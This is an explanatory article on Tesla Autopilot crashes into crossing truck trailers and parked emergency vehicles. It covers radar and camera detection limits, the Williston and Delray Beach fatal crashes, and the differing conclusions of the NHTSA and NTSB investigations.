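# Tesla Autopilot crashes into crossing trailers and parked emergency vehicles

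## How Autopilot sees the road, and who investigates its crashes

Autopilot is Tesla's name for a driver-assistance system that steers a car within its lane and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Since 2016, Tesla cars running it have repeatedly hit truck trailers crossing the road and emergency vehicles stopped in traffic lanes. Crashes into crossing trailers killed a driver near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 and another in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. In January 2018, a Model S struck a fire truck stopped in a freeway lane in Culver City, California. Neither the driver nor the car braked in any of these three crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates road safety in the United States. Its *ODI Resume* (2024) counts 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time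 to respond. Later cars running Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable software, have crashed in sun glare, fog and dust.

### The parts of the system

Autopilot combines two functions. One of them, Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC), holds a speed that the driver sets and slows for the lead vehicle, meaning the vehicle ahead in the same lane. It follows at a gap the driver chooses, measured in seconds of travel, and accelerates back to the set speed when the lane ahead clears. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates accidents, reported in its Williston report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), that TACC brakes at no more than 0.5 g. At that limit, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) takes about six seconds and 92 metres to stop.

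Autosteer steers the car and works only when TACC is on. It uses a forward camera, a radar and short-range ultrasonic sensors to find the lane markings and any vehicle directly ahead.

Forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) are independent of Autopilot and also work when a person is driving unaided. FCW shows a red car on the instrument panel and sounds a chime when a crash ahead is imminent. AEB applies the brakes by itself. According to the NTSB, it acts when a frontal collision has become unavoidable, so it mostly makes crashes less severe and only sometimes prevents them. In written answers to NHTSA after the Williston crash, Tesla said that AEB does not intervene if the driver already seems to be steering or braking to avoid a crash, because it could interfere with the driver's own manoeuvre.

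The NTSB classes TACC and Autosteer as convenience features and the other two as crash-avoidance systems. The categories overlap a little in practice, because switching on TACC also widens what the emergency braking covers. With TACC running, the car can brake for an object that the camera detects but cannot identify as a vehicle, if the radar detects it too.

### What Level 2 asks of the driver, and where

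SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. TACC alone is Level 1. TACC with Autosteer is Level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times and be ready to take over immediately. The system becomes responsible for monitoring the road only at Level 3 and above.

The NTSB, citing research going back to 1993, noted that people are poor at monitoring automation and at tasks that need passive vigilance. The first Autopilot cars checked on the driver by measuring the small twisting forces that hands exert on the steering wheel. The NTSB thought this was a weak measure of attention, because driving is mainly a visual task and a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere.

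Every such system also has an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, light and weather its makers designed it for. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, its January 2020 brief on the Delray Beach crash, lists the limits in Tesla's owner's manual. Autopilot was for limited-access highways (roads that traffic joins and leaves by ramps) with clear lane markings and no cross traffic. It was not for city streets, sharply winding roads or bad weather with poor visibility. The software did not enforce the limits on road type, so a driver could switch Autopilot on wherever the lane markings were good enough.

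Tesla told the NTSB that the concept of an operational design domain (ODD) did not apply. It argued that under the SAE standard the driver of a Level 2 car decides where the system is fit to use, and that Autopilot was safe on undivided roads too as long as the driver stayed attentive. This is consistent with how Level 2 divides the work between driver and system, but less so with the rest of the standard, which, as the NTSB pointed out, discusses the need for manufacturers to define each system's ODD clearly. The phrase "no cross traffic" also reflected a real limitation of the system. The NTSB found that Autopilot was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path, so on a road with crossings the driver was the only safeguard against hitting one.

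### Two sensors that must agree

The camera's main task on early Autopilot cars was to recognise what was ahead. Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip classified the camera's images using a large collection of images of the rear ends of vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed the agency's inquiry into the Williston crash, states that the side of a tractor-trailer would not count as a true target in that collection. Complex or unusual vehicle shapes could also delay or prevent recognition.

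The radar measured distance and closing speed. AEB braked only if both sensors detected something to brake for. This requirement reduced false alarms, which can make a car brake hard on a clear highway and endanger the vehicles behind it. However, it also meant that AEB would not brake if either sensor missed an obstacle.

In September 2016, Tesla seemed about to drop the rule that the camera and radar must agree. In *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), a post announcing version 8 of its software, the company wrote that radar had until then only supplemented the camera, but could now serve as a primary control sensor without visual confirmation. Fortune (2016) reported that the cars would first gather data and would not act on radar-based decisions until the data showed that false braking would be rare. Tesla still told investigators looking into the 2018 and 2019 crashes that AEB needed both sensors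 to agree.

### Why a crossing trailer looks parked

A radar sends out radio waves and times the echo to measure distance. It measures speed from the Doppler effect, the shift in the echo's frequency when the gap between the car and the object is changing. Cruise control came to depend on radar because of this speed measurement. *A Multi-Stage Clustering Framework for Automotive Radar Data* (2019) calls radar the only automotive sensor that delivers speed in a single measurement. But each detection consists of a distance, an angle and a relative velocity along the straight line from radar to object, according to *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021). Movement across that line produces no Doppler shift.

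A car travelling at 30 metres per second closes on a vehicle ahead doing 25 at 5 metres per second. It closes on a parked fire truck, an overhead sign or a bridge at 30. The software removes the car's own speed from each radar reading to work out which objects are moving. *SAFERad* (2025), a paper on processing radar data, calls the result the compensated velocity.

If an object moves at speed *u* at an angle φ to the line of sight, the radar registers only the part *u* cos φ. When a trailer straight ahead crosses at a right angle, φ is 90 degrees and the cosine is zero, so the radar doesn't register the trailer's own motion.

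| Object straight ahead of a car at 30 m/s | Closing speed | After removing the car's own speed |
|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle at 25 m/s | 5 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Parked fire truck | 30 m/s | 0 |
| Overhead sign or bridge | 30 m/s | 0 |
| Trailer crossing at 5 m/s | 30 m/s | 0 |

The result barely changes while the truck is still pulling out. If its front corner is 100 metres ahead and 5 metres to the side of the car's path, and it is crossing at 5 metres per second (11 mph), its speed along the line of sight is 5 × 5/100, or 0.25 metres per second. *SAFERad* puts the velocity resolution of most automotive radars at around that value, so the radar can barely distinguish the truck from a signpost. A truck crossing at 70 degrees to the car's path is easier to distinguish, because its speed along the line of sight is about 1.7 metres per second.

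Looking stationary matters because engineers had good reasons to discount stationary objects. *Super Cruise for everyone* (2018) traces the practice to the first adaptive cruise controls, some twenty years earlier. Their radars measured speed well but had low angular resolution, so they could locate objects only roughly. Designers made the systems ignore anything that wasn't moving, including trees, parked cars, bridges and signs. This worked on controlled-access freeways, where a stationary object is very rarely in the lane.

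CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) reproduced Tesla's explanation that a sign on a rise, or a bridge where the road dips beneath it, often looks like a collision course. Tesla said that neither the map data nor the GPS height reading is accurate enough to tell whether the car will pass underneath. By a rough calculation, at 92 metres, the distance TACC needs to stop from 30 metres per second, a sign five metres above the road is only about three degrees above the horizontal, and a five per cent slope tilts the car by nearly as much. If the car waits until the angle is clear, it will be too close to stop in time.

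Tesla's remedy for phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that is not there, was to let the whole fleet map these objects. Each car would note stationary radar returns and compare when it would have braked with what the driver did. If several cars drove safely past an object, it could go on what Fortune called a "whitelist". A strong return from anywhere else would then be a better reason to brake.

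The public record does not show how heavily Tesla's software discounted radar returns from stationary objects, because the released copy of Tesla's answers to NHTSA omits the explanation of how the system recognised objects and combined data from its sensors. The software cannot have ignored those returns altogether, because a 2015 Model S avoided a crash in most of the rear-end trials when NHTSA tested it on a track in 2016, and those trials included a stopped lead vehicle. A Mercedes C300 tested alongside it also avoided a crash in most of these trials. Neither car responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path.

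The radar has the same blind spot in both kinds of crash, but the camera's role differs. The camera's classifier had not been built to recognise the side of a trailer, and Tesla had not designed AEB to handle it. The system was designed, at least on paper, to handle a vehicle stopped in the lane, which makes the fire truck crash more awkward for Tesla. High speed does not explain the failure, since the car was doing about 31 mph when it hit the truck and NHTSA tests collision warnings at up to 45 mph. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), its brief on the Culver City crash, says stationary objects are a challenge for manufacturers of driver assistance generally, especially when a lead vehicle changes lane and suddenly uncovers one.

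Other manufacturers' systems had the same problem. *Radar sensor*, a page in Volvo's owner's manual, warns that the company's adaptive cruise control does not brake for slow or stationary vehicles. "It's not unique to Tesla," David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told a reporter about the fire truck crash, in an article that Carrier Management carried. NHTSA also surveyed a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers, and none reported that it had designed an AEB system up to the 2016 model year to brake for a vehicle crossing the car's path.

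### Hardware generations

Tesla has changed the sensors more than once, so the cars in these crashes did not all carry the same equipment.

| Generation | Period | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware 1 | October 2014 to October 2016 | Forward camera with Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip, forward radar, ultrasonic sensors |
| Hardware 2, 2.5 and 3 | From October 2016; version 3 from early 2019 | Eight cameras, forward radar, ultrasonic sensors, Tesla's own neural network |
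| Vision-only | From 2021, in North America | Cameras, no radar |
| Full Self-Driving | Later cars | A software package and not a set of sensors; still needs an attentive driver |

The starting date refers to the radar, which Tesla said it had added to all its cars in October 2014. Tesla gave the NTSB the dates for hardware 2 and 3. According to text from Tesla's website, copied in an IPVM forum post, the second generation's computer had more than 40 times the power of the previous one. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), an SAE magazine, mentioned Tesla's recent removal of radar in September 2021. Without radar, the cameras had to supply distance and closing speed as well as recognize objects.

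### The regulator and the accident board

Two federal agencies investigate these crashes, and they have different powers. NHTSA can order a recall. Its Office of Defects Investigation begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which it sends the manufacturer a list of formal questions. NHTSA (2016) is one such letter, sent to Tesla two months after the Williston crash and covering every US Tesla with any version of Autopilot. If the answers and the crash data give cause for concern, the office upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, in which it studies the problem more deeply and runs its own tests. Otherwise it closes the case, as it did with the Tesla case in January 2017. NHTSA wrote at the time that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

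NHTSA opened its next inquiry in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. Weeks earlier, it had issued its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving, and those reports became part of the evidence. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in June 2022. It discussed its findings with Tesla in late 2023, and Tesla filed a recall that December. In April 2024, NHTSA closed the analysis and opened a recall query to check whether the remedy worked.

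The NTSB has no power to issue orders. In a 1974 law, Congress directed it to establish the probable cause of accidents and recommend changes. It does not assign blame, and the law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. It publishes its recommendations and grades the replies. After Williston, it recommended that manufacturers confine Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for, and that NHTSA develop a way to verify this. NHTSA answered that it had no current plans to do so and would use its authority if it found a defect trend. The NTSB marked that reply "unacceptable". The grades evidently matter to NHTSA, since it asked the board, in a later response to other recommendations, to classify one of its answers as acceptable (NHTSA, 2020).

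The exchange reflects a difference in what each agency looks for. NHTSA must find a defect before it can compel a manufacturer to act, and in 2017 it found none in a system that had performed as designed. The NTSB can criticise the design itself, and it did so later that year for the same crash.

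## Williston, 2016: a trailer crossing the highway

On the afternoon of Saturday 7 May 2016, a 2015 Model S was travelling east under Autopilot on US-27A, a four-lane divided highway west of Williston, Florida. The weather was clear and the road was dry. The car was doing 74 mph where the limit was 65. A westbound truck pulling a refrigerated trailer turned left across the eastbound lanes towards a side road. The car hit the right side of the trailer without slowing down.

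The trailer's lower edge sat above the car's hood and below its headrests, so the car passed underneath and the trailer tore off its roof. The collision slowed the car too little to inflate the airbags. They inflated 8.4 seconds later, after the car had run through a culvert and two wire fences and struck a utility pole. The 40-year-old driver died of head injuries. Electrek's *A fatal Tesla Autopilot accident prompts an evaluation by NHTSA* identified him as Joshua Brown, an active member of the Tesla community who had credited Autopilot a month earlier with saving him in a near miss. The truck driver was unhurt.

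### What the car recorded

The Model S did not have a standard event data recorder, which investigators usually use to study the last seconds before a crash. Its computer kept a detailed log, but only Tesla had the software to read it, so the NTSB had to rely on the company to retrieve and interpret the data. Investigators could establish from the log how the system had responded to the road ahead, but they could not check what the camera had recorded, because the images on the car's memory card came from an earlier, unrelated event.

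| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 41 minutes | The trip begins in Cedar Key |
| 6.2 minutes | The driver switches Autosteer on after a near stop |
| 1 minute 51 seconds | The driver raises the set speed to 74 mph, his last input |
| 1 minute 35 seconds | From here on, TACC detects no vehicle ahead |
| 10.4 seconds | The car comes over a crest 1,132 feet from the point of impact (calculated) |
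| 9.7 seconds | The load on the motor starts to fall as the car heads downhill |
| 0 | Impact at 74 mph, with no warning and no braking |

Autopilot was on for 37 of the 41 minutes. During that time, the steering wheel sensor detected the driver's hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, and the longest period between alerts with no hands detected was nearly six minutes. The weight of his hands on the wheel would have been enough to register, so he probably had them off the wheel for most of the drive.

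The instrument panel warned him seven times to hold the steering wheel, and six of those warnings progressed to a chime. None reached the louder second chime, so he must have touched the wheel in time. At speeds above 45 mph, the car's software, version 7.1, waited between one and five minutes before showing the first message, and it waited longer when the car was following another vehicle. At 45 mph or less, it gave no hands-off warning except on sharper curves. A driver could keep Autopilot running for a whole trip by touching the wheel every few minutes, and this driver more or less did so.

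### The time available to stop

US-27A runs straight towards the intersection but comes over a crest 1,132 feet before it. A car travelling at 74 mph covers that distance in 10.4 seconds, which the NTSB calculated as the most time either driver could have had to see the other and respond. The car's log fits this calculation, because the motor's load began to fall 9.7 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 1,050 feet away and had just started downhill.

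Stopping takes much less room than that. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to notice the truck and reach the brake, and then brakes at only 0.5 g, he covers 271 feet before braking and 366 feet while braking, or 637 feet in all. That braking rate is the most that TACC would apply and well below what a car can manage on dry pavement. The driver could have looked away for about four and a half seconds after the crest and still stopped before the truck.

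The 10.4 seconds is an upper limit, because a truck in a turn lane is not yet an obstacle. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the report that closed the agency's inquiry into the crash, gives a lower estimate. Its reconstruction indicated that the driver should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds. At 74 mph, a car travels 760 feet in that time, which is still more than he needed.

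He did not have to stop to avoid the crash. The truck and trailer were about 72 feet long and the car struck them some 45 feet behind the front bumper, so the truck had only about 26 feet left to go before it cleared the car's path. Its speed is unknown because moving the truck the next day made some of the engine computer's crash data unavailable. Slides by NHTSA's crash investigators put the distance the truck had covered in its turn at roughly 72 feet (NHTSA, 2018). If the turn took the full seven seconds, the truck averaged about 7 mph and would have been out of the way within another three seconds.

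The same assumption shows roughly what the car could have done on its own. The front of the truck would have entered its path about 4.4 seconds before impact, when the car was nearly 480 feet away. TACC needed 366 feet to stop at its own braking limit. If the truck had picked up speed by then, the car had less room and might only have slowed before hitting it. Either way, braking would have made a large difference if the system had recognised the truck promptly.

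The NTSB concluded that either driver had time to prevent the crash. The truck driver had to give way, and the Florida Highway Patrol cited him for not doing so. A witness driving behind the truck saw the Tesla come over the crest before the truck began its turn, but the truck driver told NHTSA investigators that he "did not see" it. His blood contained THC, the active ingredient in marijuana. The NTSB could not determine from the level whether it had impaired him.

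The reason for the Tesla driver's inattention is also unknown. Investigators found no sign of fatigue, alcohol or drugs, and his phone records showed no calls or texts around the time of the crash. They could not rule out that a device distracted him, because damage to his phone and one of his laptops made the examinations inconclusive.

### Why the system did not brake

The Model S could brake for something ahead under either of two conditions, and the truck met neither. Normally, it braked for a vehicle in its own lane that the camera recognised. With TACC on, as it was at Williston, it could also brake for an unclassified object that both the camera and the radar detected.

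The camera's classifier did not cover the sides of trailers, which left only radar as a fallback, and a truck crossing at a right angle looks much like a bridge or a road sign on radar. The NTSB found no record in the car's log that the system had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. Forward collision warning (FCW) was on but gave no alert. The failure was therefore in detection, before the timing or force of braking could matter.

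Engineers had known for years that crossing traffic was difficult for automatic braking systems. In 2007 NHTSA began sponsoring a project by the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a research consortium of carmakers, to develop tests for these systems. The project, whose final report was published in 2011 and cited by NHTSA, validated radar, camera and combined systems for rear-end collisions. In the crossing-path tests, no system responded reliably, whatever its sensors or settings. The cars recognised the target "very late or not at all", partly because it was in view so briefly. The researchers also found it hard to make a system respond to crossing vehicles without increasing false braking.

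Lack of time explains less at Williston than on the test track. The truck was probably moving slowly, on an open road in daylight, and it was in view for several seconds. The bigger problem was probably that the camera had no category for the side of a trailer, which more time would not have fixed.

### Tesla's explanation and Mobileye's

Tesla gave its first public account of the crash at the end of June 2016, in a post called "A Tragic Loss" that Electrek reprinted in full. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer "against a brightly lit sky". The company called the circumstances of the impact extremely rare and cited 130 million miles of driving with Autopilot on as context for the death.

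Mobileye, which supplied the camera's image-processing chip, gave a different explanation. Its chief communications officer, Dan Galves, said that the AEB systems of the day were designed to avoid rear-end collisions, not to respond to a vehicle crossing from the side. Mobileye would add detection of vehicles turning across the car's path in 2018. Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot's automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye's system* includes both Mobileye's statement and Tesla's reply.

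Tesla replied that it had designed Autopilot in-house and that Mobileye's technology was only one component. It said that since January 2016 the system had been able to brake for anything that interrupted the ground plane (the visible surface of the road ahead), if the radar signature was consistent with an obstacle. According to Tesla, the car did not brake in this crash because of the trailer's high, white side combined with a radar signature much like that of an overhead sign.

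Mobileye and Tesla were describing different parts of the system, so both accounts can be accurate about the part they cover. Mobileye was describing the normal route to braking, which depended on recognising a vehicle. Tesla was describing the fallback for unclassified objects, in which the camera and radar checked each other. The accounts still differ on whether the system could have braked for the truck. By Mobileye's account it could not, while by Tesla's it could have under better conditions.

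The evidence favours Mobileye's account. The NTSB found that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck crossing the car's path". NHTSA similarly concluded that braking for crossing vehicles was outside the system's expected performance. When NHTSA tested a Model S on a track with a realistic dummy vehicle crossing its path, the car did not respond effectively. This suggests that the colour of the trailer and the brightness of the sky were not the main problem.

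The bright sky may still have made the trailer harder for the camera to detect. A white trailer can be hard to pick out against a pale sky even without glare, which the witness said was not a problem because the sun was high and behind the car. With no camera images from the crash, nobody outside Tesla could check. The sky is a much weaker explanation for the driver's failure to react. Tesla's sentence suggests that he looked and failed to see the trailer, whereas the NTSB attributed his lack of reaction to inattention.

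Tesla's comparison of the trailer to an overhead sign is more convincing, because it fits both the physics of the radar and the rule for unclassified objects. The trailer's height may also have affected the camera. Its lower edge passed just above the hood, so some of the road would have remained visible underneath, and a system looking for interruptions in the road surface would have had less to detect. Tesla mentioned the trailer's height but did not explain how it might have affected the camera.

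Model S owners had been running their own tests that week, and in two of them the forward collision warning sounded but the car did not brake. Tesla reminded Electrek that automatic emergency braking does not activate while the driver can still steer clear, but this can't explain the Williston crash, in which the car did not give a warning either. Tesla and Mobileye later ended their partnership. eWeek's *Tesla, Mobileye End Partnership Following Fatal Crash* reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the split was expected and would not affect plans for Autopilot.

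### NHTSA's tests and its decision

NHTSA opened its inquiry, PE16-007, on 28 June 2016. It covered 43,781 Model S and Model X cars from the 2014 to 2016 model years. The agency tested a 2015 Model S 85D on a track, with a 2015 Mercedes C300 for comparison. Each car approached a lead vehicle that was stopped, moving or slowing down. Testers repeated these scenarios with a person driving unaided, with adaptive cruise control on, and with both cruise control and lane centring on.

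Both cars handled most of these scenarios, and cruise control generally braked hard enough that emergency braking wasn't needed. Both cars failed two other NHTSA tests that were closer to the Williston crash, one with a target crossing straight ahead and one with a target turning left across the car's path. NHTSA concluded from these tests and its survey of manufacturers that Tesla's system was in line with the state of the art.

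The comparison shows that Tesla's emergency braking was no worse than its competitors', but not that a car with this blind spot should steer itself at 74 mph on a road with crossings. The Mercedes had the same weakness, and whether that was acceptable depended on how each company kept its drivers watching the road.

NHTSA examined driver behavior by reviewing Tesla crashes in which the airbags deployed during Autopilot use or within 15 seconds of it. Slightly more than half were on highways, often when another vehicle cut in or when the lead vehicle moved away and revealed a slower one. In most, the driver had less than three or four seconds to react. The Williston driver had at least seven, which was unusual, and NHTSA called distraction of that length "uncommon, but foreseeable".

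In the United States, a risk from reasonably foreseeable misuse may amount to a safety defect, so NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain which kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated, and the company had tested countermeasures. The agency accepted that these dealt with any unreasonable risk. It closed the inquiry on 19 January 2017, having identified no defect in design or performance and no incident in which the systems had failed to work as designed.

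That conclusion depends on treating the Williston crash as the result of a system limitation, as Mobileye did. If Tesla's system was supposed to brake for any obstruction that both sensors could confirm, missing a trailer across the whole lane looks more like a malfunction. NHTSA did not address this possibility, although it noted that the cars were designed to detect stationary objects in their path when TACC was on.

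### The NTSB's findings on design

The NTSB adopted its report in September 2017, eight months after NHTSA closed its case. It listed the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design, which NHTSA had not recognised as defective, contributed to the crash by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

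US-27A has intersections and private driveways, so it fell outside the limits in Tesla's manual. But Tesla told NHTSA that Autosteer was for highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings, and by that description US-27A was suitable. In a statement attached to the NTSB report, board member Christopher Hart called the manual's warning ambiguous because US-27A is arguably a highway. He added that very few owners read the manual anyway.

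The car's software used map data to classify US-27A as a "preferred" road, where it allowed Autopilot at up to 90 mph. Earlier in the trip, the driver had taken State Road 24, an undivided two-lane road that the software classified as "non-preferred". It allowed Autopilot there too, but only up to 5 mph above the speed limit. Tesla was already using road type to set the maximum speed, and it could have used the same data to decide whether Autopilot should be available.

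This is why the NTSB recommended that Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo limit their Level 2 systems to the conditions the systems were designed for. A restriction to limited-access highways would have prevented the driver from using Autopilot at the intersection where he died. It would also have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on many roads where they had used it without trouble, which may help explain why Tesla preferred to let drivers choose where to use it.

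The agencies also disagreed about the steering-wheel sensor. NHTSA counted it among the measures that addressed driver misuse and noted that Tesla had since made it stricter. The NTSB found that it was not an effective way to keep the driver engaged, and asked the six manufacturers to develop better methods. Cadillac's Super Cruise already used an infrared camera on the steering column to track the driver's head position, and Toyota had put eye tracking in its Lexus cars.

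European regulators were also moving towards much shorter intervals. A United Nations rule, due to take effect in early 2018, would require lane-keeping systems to show a warning after 15 seconds of hands-off driving and to switch off after a minute. The driver's last recorded input at Williston came 1 minute 51 seconds before impact, so a system that followed this rule would have stopped steering at least 50 seconds before the car reached the truck.

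The NTSB also recommended a standard set of crash data that investigators could read without the manufacturer's help, and it wanted companies to report crashes together with the number of miles driven with automation on. It repeated an older recommendation that vehicles broadcast their position and speed by radio, which could warn of a crossing truck even if the car's own sensors did not recognise it. However, a rule that NHTSA had proposed in January 2017 would have left out heavy trucks.

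Hart's statement, which the board's chairman joined, went further than the recommendations. He objected to the name "Autopilot" because airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when an autopilot is flying, but ordinary drivers may conclude that they can stop paying attention. NHTSA had excluded the name from its inquiry. Hart was also troubled that the system stopped the car in its lane if the driver ignored every warning. He argued that this could cause a serious collision on a fast road.

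### Version 8

Tesla changed Autopilot before either agency had reported. Its version 8 software, released to the fleet on 23 September 2016, tightened the warnings and gave the radar a larger role. On preferred roads above 45 mph, the first hands-off message now came after three minutes behind another vehicle or two minutes on an open road. Between 8 and 45 mph, it still came after ten minutes. After three warnings, Autosteer switched off and stayed unavailable for an hour or until the driver restarted the car.

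The shorter intervals alone would probably not have helped at Williston. NHTSA reported that the system counted use of the cruise control stalk as a sign of engagement, and the driver had raised his set speed 1 minute 51 seconds before impact. A two-minute timer starting then would have run out nine seconds after the crash. The three-warning limit might have helped more. He had already set off six chimes on the trip, so under version 8 he would have lost Autosteer well before the intersection, unless the threat of losing it had led him to touch the wheel more often. Either way, he would have had his hands on the wheel, but he might still not have been watching the road.

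The radar changes addressed the failure to detect the truck. Associated Press' *Tesla updates software to improve radar* (2016) reports that Musk said the changes should help avoid crashes like the one in Florida. It describes the updated cars as relying more on radar than on cameras in Autopilot mode. Tesla said the new software could use six times as many radar objects from the same hardware, with more information about each. The software would combine snapshots taken every tenth of a second into a three-dimensional picture, because it is hard to tell a real object from a stray reflection in a single snapshot.

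Radar also has weaknesses as a primary sensor. Metal reflects it like a mirror, so the dished end of a discarded soda can may look like a large obstacle. Wood and painted plastic are almost transparent to it. Fortune noted that radar is also worse than a camera at detecting people. Tesla therefore planned to introduce radar-only braking gradually. At first a car would brake only mildly for an object that the camera had missed, and it would brake at full strength only when the estimated probability of a collision reached about 99.99 per cent.

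In principle, this plan addressed the problem at Williston. Other Teslas would have driven through that intersection without recording a sign or bridge there, so a strong radar return from the trailer would not have matched anything on the fleet's list of harmless objects. The car could then have braked on radar alone. But the plan required the radar to detect the trailer early enough, and with enough confidence, when it could hardly measure the trailer's motion. Tesla later told investigators that AEB still needed the camera and radar to agree, which suggests that emergency braking, at least, never switched to relying on radar alone.

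## Delray Beach, 2019: the same crash on new hardware

Shortly before dawn on 1 March 2019, Jeremy Banner was driving to work in a 2018 Model 3 on US 441 in Delray Beach, Florida. He was heading south in the right-hand lane at 69 mph, where the limit was 55. A truck with an empty 53-foot trailer came out of a farm's driveway on his right. Its driver, who meant to cross the southbound lanes and turn north, slowed for the stop sign but did not stop.

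The Model 3 hit the left side of the trailer just behind its midpoint and went underneath, and the trailer sheared off the car's roof. The car rolled on for about 1,680 feet and stopped in the median. Banner, who was 50, died. The truck driver felt a push against his trailer, got out and found scuff marks but no car, and phoned his company to report a hit-and-run.

### Ten seconds of Autopilot

Banner switched on TACC, set to 69 mph, 12.3 seconds before impact, and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. According to the NTSB, the steering wheel sensor detected no force from his hands in the last 7.7 seconds. The car gave no warning, and neither the car nor the driver braked or steered. Tesla said in a statement reported by Courthouse News that Banner had not used Autopilot earlier in the drive and took his hands off the wheel immediately after switching it on.

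The NTSB attributed Banner's failure to react to overreliance on automation, as it had at Williston, but the evidence is weaker at Delray Beach. The Williston driver had used Autopilot for 37 of his 41 minutes on the road and set off a series of warnings, while Banner had used it for less than ten seconds. His phone records showed no calls or texts around the time of the crash, and tests found no alcohol or common drugs. His wife described him as vigilant when he drove with Autopilot on. The wheel sensor could not show where he was looking, so the main sign of inattention is that he did not react to a truck crossing in front of him.

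No hands-off warning could have come in time. Tesla had considerably shortened the delay before the first warning since 2016, and it now ranged from 60 seconds at 25 mph to 10 seconds at 90 mph. At 69 mph, the warning would have appeared after about 25 seconds, when the car would have travelled about 2,530 feet. Even the 15-second limit in the United Nations rule would have been too long. A hands-off timer cannot catch a driver who looks away for eight seconds, but a camera that tracks the driver's eyes might.

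### How much time there was

A security camera at the farm recorded another car passing in front of the truck, in the left southbound lane, about four seconds before the crash. The truck began to cross only after that car passed. Banner was then roughly 400 feet away.

The Williston driver had far more time than Banner, up to 10.4 seconds. If Banner had taken 2.5 seconds to react and then braked at 0.5 g, he would have needed about 570 feet to stop, more road than he had. If he had reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked hard, at 0.8 g, he would have needed about 350 feet.

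He could also have avoided the crash without stopping. The truck was moving at about 11 mph and needed to travel about 25 more feet to clear his lane, which would have taken about a second and a half. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action. That seems right, but the margin was small, and he would have had to watch the road almost continuously. The road had no artificial lighting near the intersection, but the trailer had side marker lights and reflective tape, and a driver who noticed the truck approaching the stop sign would have had some extra warning.

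| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and limit | 74 mph in a 65 zone | 69 mph in a 55 zone |
| Light | Afternoon sun | Before dawn |
| Autosteer last switched on | 6.2 minutes before impact | 9.9 seconds before impact |
| Time to see the truck and respond | At least 7 seconds, at most 10.4 | About 4 seconds from when it began to cross |
| Truck's front enters the car's path (estimated) | 4.4 seconds before impact | 2.7 seconds before impact |
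| Warning or braking | None | None |

If the truck held a steady 11 mph, as the last estimate assumes, the car was about 270 feet away when the truck blocked its lane. If TACC had immediately braked at 0.5 g, the limit the NTSB reported for the Williston car, the car would have reached the truck's path at about 27 mph, with only the last few feet of trailer still in the way. Full emergency braking could have stopped the car. DSHR's Blog (2023) summarises a Washington Post reconstruction which found that braking 160 feet before impact would have prevented the crash. A car needs about that distance to stop from 69 mph at 1 g, which is close to the limit for tyres on dry pavement. Braking would have had to start about 1.6 seconds before impact, which left the system roughly one second to recognise the truck after its front entered the lane.

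### What was new in the car

Tesla replaced most of the equipment in the almost three years between the two crashes. The Williston car had one forward camera and Mobileye's chip. Banner's Model 3 had eight cameras, three of them facing forward (long-range, short-range and wide-angle), and Tesla's own neural network interpreted the images. The car also had an event data recorder, and Tesla could give investigators about six seconds of video from before the crash, whereas they had no images from Williston.

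The new cameras may have done slightly better than the old one. Tesla told the NTSB that the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat". The word "consistently" suggests that the system detected the truck intermittently, whereas the Williston log contained no sign that the car had identified the truck in that crash at all. Any improvement made no difference to the outcome, because AEB still required the camera and radar detections to match, and Tesla said that they never did. The radar had the same difficulty as before with a trailer crossing at a right angle.

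Tesla also told investigators that it had not designed its collision warning or emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic, or to prevent crashes at high speeds. This is hard to reconcile with its 2016 claim that the Williston car could have braked for the trailer under better conditions. By 2019 Tesla's position was close to the one Mobileye had taken in 2016.

The software still allowed Autopilot on roads with cross traffic. In the five miles around the crash site, 34 side roads and driveways met US 441, and the median had 17 gaps where vehicles could cross. On average, Banner would have passed a junction about every eight seconds. Guards at the farm estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles went in or out of its gate each day.

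### The NTSB's findings and Tesla's silence

As at Williston, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention. It again listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it let the driver disengage from driving, and it added Tesla's failure to limit the system to suitable roads. The board also named NHTSA as a contributor for not developing a way to verify that manufacturers set such limits. NHTSA had already told the board that it had no plans to do this.

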